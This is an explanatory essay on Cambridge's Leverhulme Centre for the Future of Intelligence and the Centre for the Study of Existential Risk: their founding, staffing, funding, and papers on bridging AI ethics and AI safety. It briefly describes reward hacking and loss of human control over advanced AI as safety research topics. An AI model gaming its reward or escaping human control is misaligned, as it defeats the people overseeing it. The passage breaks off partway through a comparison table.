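# AI ethics and long-term AI risk at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

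## What are the two Cambridge centres, and what separates AI ethics from AI safety?

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at the University of Cambridge studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence. It opened in October 2016 on a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. The plan for it came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer founded in 2012 to study threats of human extinction or civilisational collapse. The two centres have shared staff and a research programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. Both have belonged to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023.

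CFI's founders set it up to study both what AI is doing to people now and what far more capable AI might do to everyone later. Elsewhere, these questions are mostly studied by separate research communities, which sometimes quarrel in public. If the Cambridge researchers wrote papers and ran projects together, the separation elsewhere may owe more to habit and institutions than to the subjects. Merely sharing a building would be much weaker evidence of this.

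### Two fields

AI ethics is research on the harms and injustices of AI systems in use. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists bias, misinformation from deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy consumption among its usual topics. Researchers might ask whether a system that screens job applicants treats some groups worse than others, and who is responsible if it does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field's methods to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the social study of how technology gets made and used. In this view, unfair results come from data, institutions and old inequalities acting together. Technical fixes are seldom enough, so ethicists also press for regulation and for involving affected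 people in design. Their best-known outlets are two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field grew rapidly once deployed AI systems began to do harm that people could see and document.

AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. The worst case is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they credit a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophical worry into an engineering agenda of five problems:

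- A system may cause side effects that its designers never thought to rule out.
- It may find a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.
- People may be unable to supervise it once its work outruns their capacity to check.
- It may do damage while trying things out.
- It may fail when conditions differ from those of its training.

Safety researchers tend to treat "alignment", the fit between a system's goals and human ones, as a property they can test for using benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). They publish at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and often argue on web forums such as LessWrong. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, has shaped the field's priorities and funded much of its research.

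If a hiring system marks women down, an ethicist will want to know whose past decisions supplied the training data, who bought the system, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. A safety researcher is more likely to see a system optimising a badly chosen measure, and to wonder whether a correction that works here would also work on a system capable enough to hide the fault. Both sets of questions are useful, and some of the work overlaps. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers from the two fields, found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

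The two fields still disagree, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think that one of the deepest disagreements is over probability. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while ethicists tend to think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. That estimate affects how urgent the problem seems and how much money it deserves. Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values. Safety work leans utilitarian and counts the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two researchers could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about what to fund.

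Outsiders often describe the two fields as hostile camps because many ethicists say talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming, and safety researchers reply that ethicists dismiss a catastrophic danger without refuting it. The dispute became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and other researchers attacked this as a distraction. Häggström, who places himself nearer the safety side, found that demands for the other camp to step back come overwhelmingly from ethicists.

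CFI's founders relied on an older pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", which can mislead. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, and that loss of control could do significant harm within a decade. The labels conflate when a harm occurs with how capable the system is and how certain or severe the harm is. In the founders' documents, "long-term" usually means the consequences of human-level or greater machine intelligence, whenever that arrives.

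AI ethics and AI safety can relate in more ways than a division into two camps suggests. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a scheme by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that lists four: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. Sharing a centre makes confrontation awkward and disengagement harder, but its members could still practise either coexistence or bridging.

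### How CSER began

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalled that he had heard such ideas before, but never from anyone so firmly grounded in the software business. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who had long warned about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. Price introduced Rees to Tallinn, and the three set out to found a centre.

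The University of Cambridge announced their proposal in November 2012. It covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. The founders used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology. They excluded asteroids and volcanoes, which they considered comparatively well studied and probably less dangerous.

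Price's own case for worrying about AI had three steps. First, biological accidents, such as the size of the birth canal and the calories a body can spare, set the level and shape of human intelligence. Second, this intelligence is why humans dominate their environment. Third, technology will probably get round the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities. To the objection that computers will never really think, Price answered that what matters is what a machine can control. An automated furniture factory could take resources people depend on without being able to do philosophy. In the university's announcement, he compared humanity's possible position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans manage the environment for their own purposes, without any particular hostility.

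Price was less gloomy than Tallinn, and wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for that degree of pessimism. He wanted to shift some probability from bad outcomes to good ones, and to make the subject respectable. He argued that if serious academics avoided studying these risks because they sounded like science fiction, that was a further danger, and that an old university was well placed to remove it.

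Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, later wrote on LessWrong that the centre's first postdoctoral researcher arrived in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. CSER therefore had almost no research staff when its leaders prepared a bid for a second centre.

### Who started CFI

The second centre, CFI, was announced on 3 December 2015. The Leverhulme Trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking" and chosen four new research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years. The other three were for forensic science, functional materials and climate change mitigation. Price was to lead CFI, with the machine-learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. It would have partners, or "spokes", at three other universities: Oxford, under Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute there; Imperial College London, under Murray Shanahan; and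 the University of California, Berkeley, under the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

Announcements from the time leave little doubt that the long-term risk side initiated this mixed centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, that the proposal "was developed at CSER". In *New Leverhulme Centre on the future of AI*, posted on the effective altruism movement's forum, he described it as "developed by us at CSER" and thanked the movement for its financial and intellectual support of work on existential risk.

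CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), however, shares credit for the new centre with CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* likewise describes the roles of CSER and CRASSH as pivotal. Humanities scholars therefore helped design the new centre. None of the announcements credits a group working on algorithmic bias or fairness. Few such organised groups existed, since the conference series now called FAccT and AIES both began only in 2018. Research on bias and fairness was still taking shape as a field, so the founders were not reconciling two established camps.

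Descriptions of the new centre's scope varied a little with the audience. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Future of Life Institute's audience that CFI would have the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", with a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. A description for effective altruists called the remit only "slightly broader". The Leverhulme Trust (2016) told its readers that it was funding a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI. The University of Cambridge's general press release, which its engineering department reprinted as *The future of intelligence*, gave both concerns equal weight with the phrase "both short and long term".

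The near-term example in Ó hÉigeartaigh's posts was lethal autonomous weapons, which are a serious present-day problem but quite different from the bias and privacy issues that dominate research at AI ethics conferences.

### What the breadth was for

Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the press release that CFI would take CSER's concerns about high-level AI and "place those concerns in a broader context". He listed its themes as the different kinds of intelligence, responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. He also wanted ten years of funding to let talented people expect lasting careers in the subject. The grant would create about ten postdoctoral posts across disciplines and universities. Price spoke of building a broad community with a common purpose.

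Price's 2016 essay *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* gives the fullest statement of why short-term questions were not enough. He borrowed an image from Tallinn, in which humanity sets off into space in a fleet of giant ships. Someone has to make sure that the ships are safe and controllable, that everyone aboard has food and a place to live, and that the fleet has a destination. Price thought that the first two tasks were already getting most of the attention in AI and that hardly anyone was doing the third. The later quarrel separated safety from short-term effects such as jobs, but Price groups them together and distinguishes both from the question of which long-run future to steer for.

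These are publicity documents and a magazine essay, so they cannot show everything the founders had in mind. In them, the founders argue for breadth on grounds of context, careers and community, but none of them argues that researchers who study unfair algorithms and those who study loss of control need each other's results. A centre could do everything the founders publicly promised even if the two groups worked separately.

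CFI's short-term work grew quickly. Just before the launch, the University of Cambridge (2016) called CFI the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term", and listed responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy alongside autonomous weapons. Price later counted ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an account for philosophers of science. By then the technical projects included aligning AI with human values and making machine-learning systems fair and interpretable.

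### Hawking, Boden and the first directors

Two speakers at the launch on 19 October 2016 warned of different dangers. Stephen Hawking, whose speech appears in full in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, and also the last. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so he thought computers could, in theory, exceed human intelligence. In time, he said, AI "could develop a will of its own" in conflict with humanity's. He also mentioned nearer dangers, including powerful weapons, economic disruption and new ways for the few to oppress the many.

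Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex and a member of CFI's advisory board, said that AI has limitations "which present grave dangers given uncritical use". She had long doubted the danger from human-level AI. According to Chace, in *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, she said at CSER that such AI was feasible in principle but that anyone expecting it within a century would be disappointed. AI's progress since then has made that forecast look less likely, but her worry about uncritical use does not depend on it. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Boden (2018) later argued that computers have no needs and therefore cannot care about anything, which makes them largely unsuitable for work that depends on a relationship between persons. In her view, a much more capable machine would still lack needs, and people might be more tempted to give it such work.

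Hawking thought the gravest danger grows as machines become more able, while Boden thought it comes from people who credit machines with abilities they lack. The two warnings are compatible, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence printed both endorsements on its home page. But Hawking's warning calls for research on how to control systems that do not yet exist, while Boden's calls for research on where people use AI now and which judgements they should keep for themselves. Boden does not represent AI ethics as a whole, since she thought its usual list of privacy and human rights left out people's psychological needs.

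CFI's leaders came mostly from CSER. Price was academic director of both centres and kept the CFI post until October 2021. Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's executive director. Stephen Cave, who became CFI's executive director in July 2016, came from outside CSER. He had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy, had then worked as a British diplomat and a writer, and had written a book on immortality. His first task was to set up the centre (University of Cambridge, 2016).

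Replying on LessWrong to a review of what AI safety organisations had produced in 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that getting CFI running had taken up much of CSER's leadership time, especially his own, through 2016 and 2017. He expected this to lead to more work on AI safety, strategy and governance. He added that CFI "also separately works on near term and non-AI safety-related topics".

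## How were people, programmes and money divided between the two concerns?

CFI began as a loose set of projects. When Price counted ten of them, each had an academic leader, most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and most involved a second university or another outside partner. He called the projects the "root structure" of the community he hoped to grow, because each would connect researchers in its own field to the centre. By mid-2019 CFI had begun to group its projects into programmes, and it settled on five, only one of which took the long-term future of AI as its main subject.

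### The five programmes

Algorithmic transparency and the effects of AI on democracy, two of the subjects the university listed at the launch, became projects within AI: Trust and Society. This programme studies the AI systems people use today, and how to preserve fairness, accountability and democracy while using them. According to Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, the transparency project examines how deployed systems reach their decisions, when people can rely on them and when they may fail. The democracy project examines what kind of politics could control AI, and what kind AI might produce. A third project, Faith and AI, aims to consult religious leaders, including some from outside the Abrahamic traditions. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher, leads the programme. According to the University of Cambridge's page *Adrian Weller*, he also heads work on "Safe and Ethical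 AI" at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

The AI: Narratives and Justice programme belongs mainly to the humanities. CFI's *AI: Narratives and Justice* starts from the fact that people imagined intelligent machines, from the golden servants of the Greek god Hephaestus to Karel Čapek's robots, long before anyone could build them. These stories affect how people now develop, receive and regulate the real technology. The programme's first two projects studied such stories, one in the English-speaking West and the other around the world. CFI then planned three more, on the history of AI, on gender, and on "decolonising" AI, which meant examining how AI can worsen racial and ethnic injustice or help to undo it. The programme's directors have also come from the humanities. CogX's *Dr Sarah Dillon* profiles one, a lecturer in literature and film, and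 the Pulitzer Center's *Maya Indira Ganesh* profiles a later co-director, who has a doctorate in cultural studies.

The Kinds of Intelligence programme is hard to assign to either ethics or safety. It compares machines, humans and other animals, and its ultimate aim, according to CFI's *Kinds of intelligence*, is to map the space of possible intelligences, whether biological, artificial or hybrid. The researchers expected such a map to improve predictions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, and assessments of its benefits and risks. They have worked on consciousness, creativity, how research on animal cognition and machine learning can inform each other, and better tests of what AI systems can do. Henry Shevlin and John Burden co-direct the programme, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College is also a member.

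The remaining two programmes were AI: Futures and Responsibility, which CFI shares with CSER, and Philosophy and Ethics of AI. In CFI's later list of programmes, AI: Innovation & Praxis appears in place of Philosophy and Ethics of AI. The newer programme studies how people create AI and use it in creative work, and develops tools and methods for beneficial AI. It is unclear whether the philosophers moved into it or spread out among the other programmes. No programme on the later list has "ethics" in its title, although fairness and justice remain central to two of them.

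These divisions follow academic disciplines at least as closely as any disagreement about AI. CFI put a literary scholar who studies robots in fiction and an engineer who studies transparent algorithms in different programmes, though both count as working on present-day AI. Researchers on bias and researchers on catastrophe might also have been separated by discipline, without any hostility between them.

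### AI: Futures and Responsibility

AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), directed by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is the formal link between the two centres. Its website lists three aims: to understand how AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways, to find ways to improve those effects, and to work with governments and companies to put them into practice. According to the Trust & Technology Initiative, the group has worked on the malicious use of AI and methods for exploring different AI futures, and has made recommendations to the UK, the EU and the UN.

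CFI divides its *AI: Futures and responsibility* programme into four strands. One is foresight, or working out which possibilities may soon become pressing. A second covers governance, ethics and responsible innovation, and a third covers safety, security and risk. The fourth, a project on the global politics of AI, also belongs to Narratives and Justice. The programme therefore covers more than loss of control. CFI says the governance strand addresses both near-term and long-term effects, and that some of the safety problems are immediate.

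CFI had already tried to connect the two literatures in an older project on responsible innovation. The project started from an open letter from a conference in Puerto Rico, in which AI researchers called for work on the benefits of AI to society as well as on its capabilities. CFI compared the letter's message with the work of Jack Stilgoe and colleagues in science and technology studies, who define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" through shared stewardship of science in the present. CFI also asked what AI developers could learn about regulation from earlier technologies, and how company leaders could balance current commercial duties with later challenges. CFI's profile of Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the project alongside the four strands of AI:FAR.

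Jess Whittlestone, a senior research fellow at CFI from 2018 to 2021, worked on questions that fell between near-term and long-term concerns. According to the Trust & Technology Initiative, she led a project based at both CFI and CSER on how AI below human level might still have extreme and lasting effects, and what people could do about them now. She planned to begin with a research agenda and methods for combining technical expertise with the views of a broad range of people AI might affect.

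CFI lists fourteen people under AI:FAR, and half of them also belong to other programmes. Shevlin and Burden co-direct Kinds of Intelligence. Eleanor Drage, Kerry McInerney, Jonnie Penn and Apolline Taillandier also work in Narratives and Justice, and Stephen Cave, as head of the centre, belongs to several programmes. This is more overlap than the programme titles suggest. But the list doesn't show how researchers divide their time. It also mixes full members with associates and still includes Whittlestone, who left in 2021. The project on global politics belongs to both AI:FAR and Narratives and Justice, which could account for several of the shared names.

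Ó hÉigeartaigh is the clearest example of someone with responsibilities in both centres. According to the page *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he led the setting up of CSER with its founders from 2013 to 2015, ran its major research projects from 2015 to 2020, and returned as acting director from 2021 to 2023. Price was academic director of both centres until 2021, so the connection between CFI and CSER depended heavily on him and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

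More recent job titles usually attach a person to one centre. In 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* listed academics alphabetically. Of the first fifteen, eight belonged to CFI, two to CSER and five to a third centre, for human-inspired AI. None had posts in two of the three centres. This suggests that joint appointments were the exception, but it is weak evidence about who works with whom, because a university has to assign each job to a department or centre for administrative reasons.

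CFI's leadership has also moved away from the people who founded CSER. Cave became academic director and Rachel Adams executive director. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, she founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable uses of AI. That work seems closer to the ethics side, but her centre also produced a paper on an African agenda for AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh (posting as Sean_o_h) recommended in a forum comment.

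AI:FAR joins CSER to the part of CFI whose interests were already closest to CSER's. It is good evidence that the two centres cooperated, but much weaker evidence that ethics and safety researchers did, because two institutions could share a programme on long-term risk while most of the people who study bias and justice worked elsewhere. AI:FAR's staff list, which includes people from Narratives and Justice, is more direct evidence on that question.

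### A quarter of 25 posts

The best available figure for how CFI divided its effort comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an attempt to count everyone working on AI safety, published on the effective altruism movement's forum in September 2025. The count was in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers make one. It listed 25 at CFI and 3 at CSER, out of 489 at organisations doing non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

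Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the figure for CFI was too high for this purpose. He wrote that CFI covered "a very broad range" of governance, ethics and humanities topics, and that only a subset, "maybe a quarter?", was specifically relevant to the governance of transformative AI. That term usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The subset consisted of AI:FAR and "a big chunk" of Kinds of Intelligence, which mainly tests AI systems and advises policymakers based on the results.

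A quarter of 25 is a little over six posts, which leaves about nineteen for everything else. AI:FAR shares those six posts with part of another programme, so it must have had fewer than six itself, and most of the fourteen people on its staff list must have given it only part of their time or none. Adding all three of CSER's posts would bring the Cambridge total to about nine, although CSER also studies risks unrelated to AI. In the same count, the Centre for the Governance of AI had 40.

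The estimate deserves some trust because Ó hÉigeartaigh had inside knowledge of the centre and was making its contribution to AI safety look smaller. But he put a question mark after it, and the post's figure of 25 was also rough. The post's author had found organisations with an AI research tool, estimated their staff numbers from their websites, and guessed what fraction worked on safety. The author accepted that he might have overestimated CFI and offered to lower the figure. Another commenter objected that the method counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so it missed researchers elsewhere who did similar work under a different label.

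The other three-quarters cannot all be counted as AI ethics either. They include scholars of literature and history, and probably the part of Kinds of Intelligence that studies animals and consciousness. The estimate also doesn't cover the balance when the Leverhulme grant was new, or how many papers the two groups wrote together. It does show that by 2025 existential risk was not CFI's main subject, despite the centre's origins at CSER, though the centre still worked on it.

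### Who paid for what

The Leverhulme grant paid for the core of CFI, and other funders then paid for particular kinds of work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company DeepMind jointly funded the Narratives and Justice programme's project on AI stories around the world. DeepMind was also an industry partner of the Kinds of Intelligence programme. From 2021 to 2023, the US military's research agency, DARPA, funded that programme's RECOG-AI project to build a framework and benchmarks for measuring what AI systems can do.

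The largest outside grant to the ethics side came from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation concerned with democracy, social cohesion and climate change. It gave €3.8 million to Bonn and Cambridge for *Desirable Digitalisation: Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures* (University of Bonn, 2022). The philosopher Markus Gabriel led the project in Bonn and Cave led it in Cambridge. Half of the money went to Cambridge, according to *Cambridge Awarded €1.9M to Stop AI Undermining 'Core Human Values'*, a Cambridge press release reprinted by I-Connect007. The project was to run for five years from its opening event in September 2022, which comes to about €380,000 a year for Cambridge, perhaps a third of what the Leverhulme Trust provided each year for CFI and all its partner universities.

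Cambridge planned to use the money to develop anti-discriminatory design principles with the AI industry, and to write toolkits and training that would help developers avoid building inequalities of gender, class and race into their products. This work would count as AI ethics at the field's own conferences. Desirable Digitalisation lists CFI and a Bonn centre as its principal research centres, with CSaP and a Bonn laboratory on sustainable AI as partners. It does not list CSER or AI:FAR in either role.

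Some of the research Mercator funded went beyond harms happening now. Desirable Digitalisation's *Rethinking Desirable AI* describes a project by Chelsea Haramia on the overlap between the ethics of technology and the ethics of outer space. The project contributes to a British network's plans for what to do if astronomers detect an extraterrestrial signal. In another project, Tomasz Hollanek, with Drage and others, develops resources to help journalists describe the risks and benefits of AI without repeating misleading stories about it.

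CSER raised money from a different set of donors. According to *CSER funding update new sponsors*, CSER's early supporters included a member of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, and the head of a New York investment fund who had once worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their gifts paid for workshops, publicity and grant writing. CSER tells potential donors in *Support us* that none of its work would be possible without such backing.

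Larger sums came later from organisations that worry about existential risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the effective altruism forum's entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a grant of $1 million for CSER. The institute's support paid for a five-year post for CSER's director, Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. CSER said it could not have recruited him otherwise. This money went to the centre's work on existential risks in general, so not all of it can be counted as spending on AI safety.

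In April 2024 CSER announced that its researcher Alexandru Marcoci had won funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The money came from a programme for testing how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Researchers in the Leverhulme Centre's Kinds of Intelligence programme also build tests of AI capabilities, so funders with quite different purposes paid for related work in the two centres.

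It is much less clear who paid for AI:FAR. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists run, made a grant connected with Cambridge's AI work. But it is unclear how much of the larger grants to CSER reached the joint programme, or whether CFI's core money paid its salaries.

### Did separate money keep the groups apart?

Separate funding may have discouraged CFI and CSER from working together. Mercator funded CFI to work on justice and sustainability, while the Future of Life Institute funded CSER to work on existential risk. Neither funder appears to have asked the two groups to collaborate. Research grants usually pay named people to do specified work, so a researcher paid by Mercator has limited time to write a paper with a colleague who studies loss of control.

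The separate grants may have deepened a division, but they can't have created it, because they came too late. CFI had begun to group its projects into programmes by mid-2019. The Mercator grant came in 2022, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the director's post at about the same time or slightly later. CFI also had ten years of Leverhulme money to spend across both concerns, so if its leaders had wanted joint projects above all, they could have funded them well before the separate grants arrived.

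People sometimes worked on both concerns even when the funding was separate. Drage worked on the Mercator project about journalism and also appears on AI:FAR's staff list. The University of Cambridge presents CFI as a single cause in its appeal for donors, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The university asks companies and philanthropists to support work that ranges from algorithmic transparency and feminist AI to automated warfare and consciousness, in the near, middle and long term. The appeal quotes Hawking's warning from the launch, but its examples of research include neither extinction nor loss of control.

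It is impossible to tell whether funders kept the groups apart or paid for work that researchers already preferred to do separately without accounts showing which grants paid whose salaries, and the applications that funders rejected. A rejected proposal for joint work would be much better evidence than a list of successful grants, because it would show that researchers wanted to collaborate and could not.

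A shortage of money may have mattered as much as where the money came from. In another forum comment, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that funders had lost interest in academic work on AI safety and governance, partly because they thought the most exciting work was happening inside AI companies. He blamed career advice for sending ethically motivated people to those companies when they might otherwise have accepted academic pay and insecurity. If he is right, AI:FAR had trouble attracting money and recruits from the movement most concerned about its subject, and would have struggled to grow however well it got on with the rest of CFI.

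## What did Cambridge researchers argue about the divide itself?

While CFI was sorting its projects into programmes, several people at or near the two Cambridge centres asked whether near-term and long-term research should be separate. They published three papers between 2019 and 2021. All three recommend more contact between the two sides, but they differ over what keeps them apart.

The divide could be between the problems, so that progress on one does nothing for the other. It could also be between communities whose members don't read or trust each other, or who compete for the same money. Either can occur without the other. Dentists and engineers work on unrelated problems without any hostility, while two groups of physicists may fall out over a question they share. So if the problems of AI ethics and AI safety turn out to be connected, researchers have a reason to cooperate, but they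 may still not want to.

### Baum's new camps

An earlier proposal, by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, started from the communities. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called people who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who want it to go to AI that could transform the world "futurists". Without taking a side, Baum observed that both groups included people who cared about AI's effects on society and people who mainly wanted to build clever machines. He proposed dividing people along that line instead, with "societalists" from both groups on one side and "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake, on the other.

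Baum thought societalists could work together to do technical research that makes any AI system more beneficial, press for policies that would stay useful as the technology changed, and make it normal for AI researchers to care about social effects. He advised them to emphasise near-term issues, because AI researchers and policymakers already found these more interesting. He expected good habits formed around today's systems to carry over to later ones, and some researchers who began thinking about ethics to end up caring about future generations.

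Baum calls this a win for both sides, but it benefits the futurists more. A presentist who thinks long-term concerns are a distraction would hardly welcome a scheme that recruits people to them. Baum ends by rewriting a passage from a newspaper article in which Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had called fears of superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination already built into AI systems. His version is more conciliatory because it leaves out her complaint. He instead calls triumphalism about AI's intellectual achievements the distraction, and lists the existential threat alongside discrimination as something to worry about.

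The Cambridge papers don't ask anyone to join a new faction.

### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on connected problems

In January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the executive directors of CFI and CSER, published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They mention two "seemingly separate communities", but their main claim is about the problems. They think people often make the mistake of seeing the short-term and longer-term issues as entirely disconnected.

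Most of their case concerns the effect of present decisions on the long run. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), a report on the fund's grants, includes a review of the article. The reviewer disagreed with it, but found three links in it:

- If developers build advanced AI out of today's machine learning, some of their present design decisions may be hard to undo, and may matter more as systems become more capable.
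- If people can foresee a social change, such as automation taking lorry drivers' jobs, governments can prepare for it now, for example by planning retraining.
- The norms and institutions that people create for today's AI will have long-term effects, so anyone who cares about the long term should care about them.

Explainability, one of the article's examples, involves the first and third links. If regulators require that people be able to understand how an automated system reached its decision, more money goes into transparent systems, and developers may give up techniques that are powerful but opaque. In the short run, a customer can find out why a bank refused a loan. Much later, people supervising a far more capable system may inherit better methods for seeing how it works. The article makes a similar argument about weapons. A firm precedent that only a human can decide to kill might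 lead developers to enhance human abilities instead of replacing them.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also think researchers on short-term issues could benefit from the long-termists' forecasting and their work on contingencies. Separation harms both groups, because long-term researchers who ignore present policy miss decisions that will constrain them later, and near-term researchers may be surprised by problems that others had foreseen.

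Later work supports the claim that the problems are connected. Roytburg and Miller pair transparency, an ethics topic, with interpretability, a safety topic, because both deal with systems whose workings people cannot see. They also pair accountability with the safety problem of supervising complex systems reliably. Häggström thinks the continuities have become especially clear in research on large language models. This supports the first link, which depends on advanced AI developing from current methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* likewise recommends that the two fields start from research problems they share.

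However, a real connection can still be too weak to change what anyone should do. Almost any policy on a new technology could affect the distant future somehow. Somebody needs to show that the long-run benefit of studying loan decisions is large compared with what a safety researcher could achieve by working directly on loss of control, before that researcher switches. The article, at two pages, was too short to show this. The fund's reviewer thought it made the gap look smaller than it is, partly by counting mass unemployment as a long-term concern alongside AI beyond human control.

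The argument also gives safety researchers a stronger reason to cooperate than it gives ethicists. Present regulation might help decide whether a catastrophe happens, which by safety researchers' own standards is an excellent reason to pay attention to it. The argument doesn't require ethicists to care about loss of control, and the reason it gives them is that other people's forecasts might be useful. If those forecasts turn out to be poor, ethicists would still have all their earlier reasons for studying hiring software, but not this reason to cooperate.

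The same imbalance appears in how research on these links was funded at CFI. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund announced a grant of $75,080 to employ Jess Whittlestone at CFI for a year. She proposed to study "short-term" AI policy issues from a long-term perspective, such as surveillance that leads to authoritarian government and disinformation that prevents a society from making decisions together. She also planned to spend about 30% of her time learning more machine learning. The fund said that CFI would not otherwise have paid for this, and that she would have had to look for another outside grant. Postdoctoral researchers often have to raise their own salaries, so this doesn't mean the centre was uninterested. But it was relying on money from the long-term side to study these connections only months after its executive director had argued in print that they deserved more attention.

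### Prunkl and Whittlestone on four dimensions

Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the more basic objection that "near-term" and "long-term" were poor categories. In their 2020 AIES conference paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they compared how writers had defined the labels and found that some used a different criterion for each. One career guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. By these definitions, a present problem that will get much worse with more advanced AI is both near-term and long-term, while a problem that slightly better systems will cause in ten years is neither.

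Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects fairly certain and well understood, or uncertain and speculative?
- Extremity: does it consider effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

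Each dimension is a spectrum. People who call an issue near-term or long-term might be referring to capabilities or impacts. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why researchers choose a topic. Some want to work on questions they can study well, while others want to work on the outcomes that would matter most if they happened. These motives conflict because the most extreme outcomes are often the ones people understand least. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the divide.

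Three cases, placed on all four dimensions, show how this works.

| | Facial recognition in policing | AI-written disinformation | Loss of control over an advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems that police forces already use | Existing language models and their near successors | Probably well beyond today's systems; how far beyond is disputed |
| Impacts | Wrongful arrests now; over decades, less freedom to meet and protest | Deceived voters now; over decades, no shared way to settle facts | Perhaps within years, perhaps much later; possibly permanent |
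| Certainty | High for mistaken identity, low for slow political effects | High that people will try it, low for how far it changes beliefs | Low; researchers disagree about whether it is even likely |
| Extremity | Severe for the person arrested; extreme if it keeps a dictatorship in power | Often limited; extreme if a society cannot respond to a crisis | Up to human extinction |

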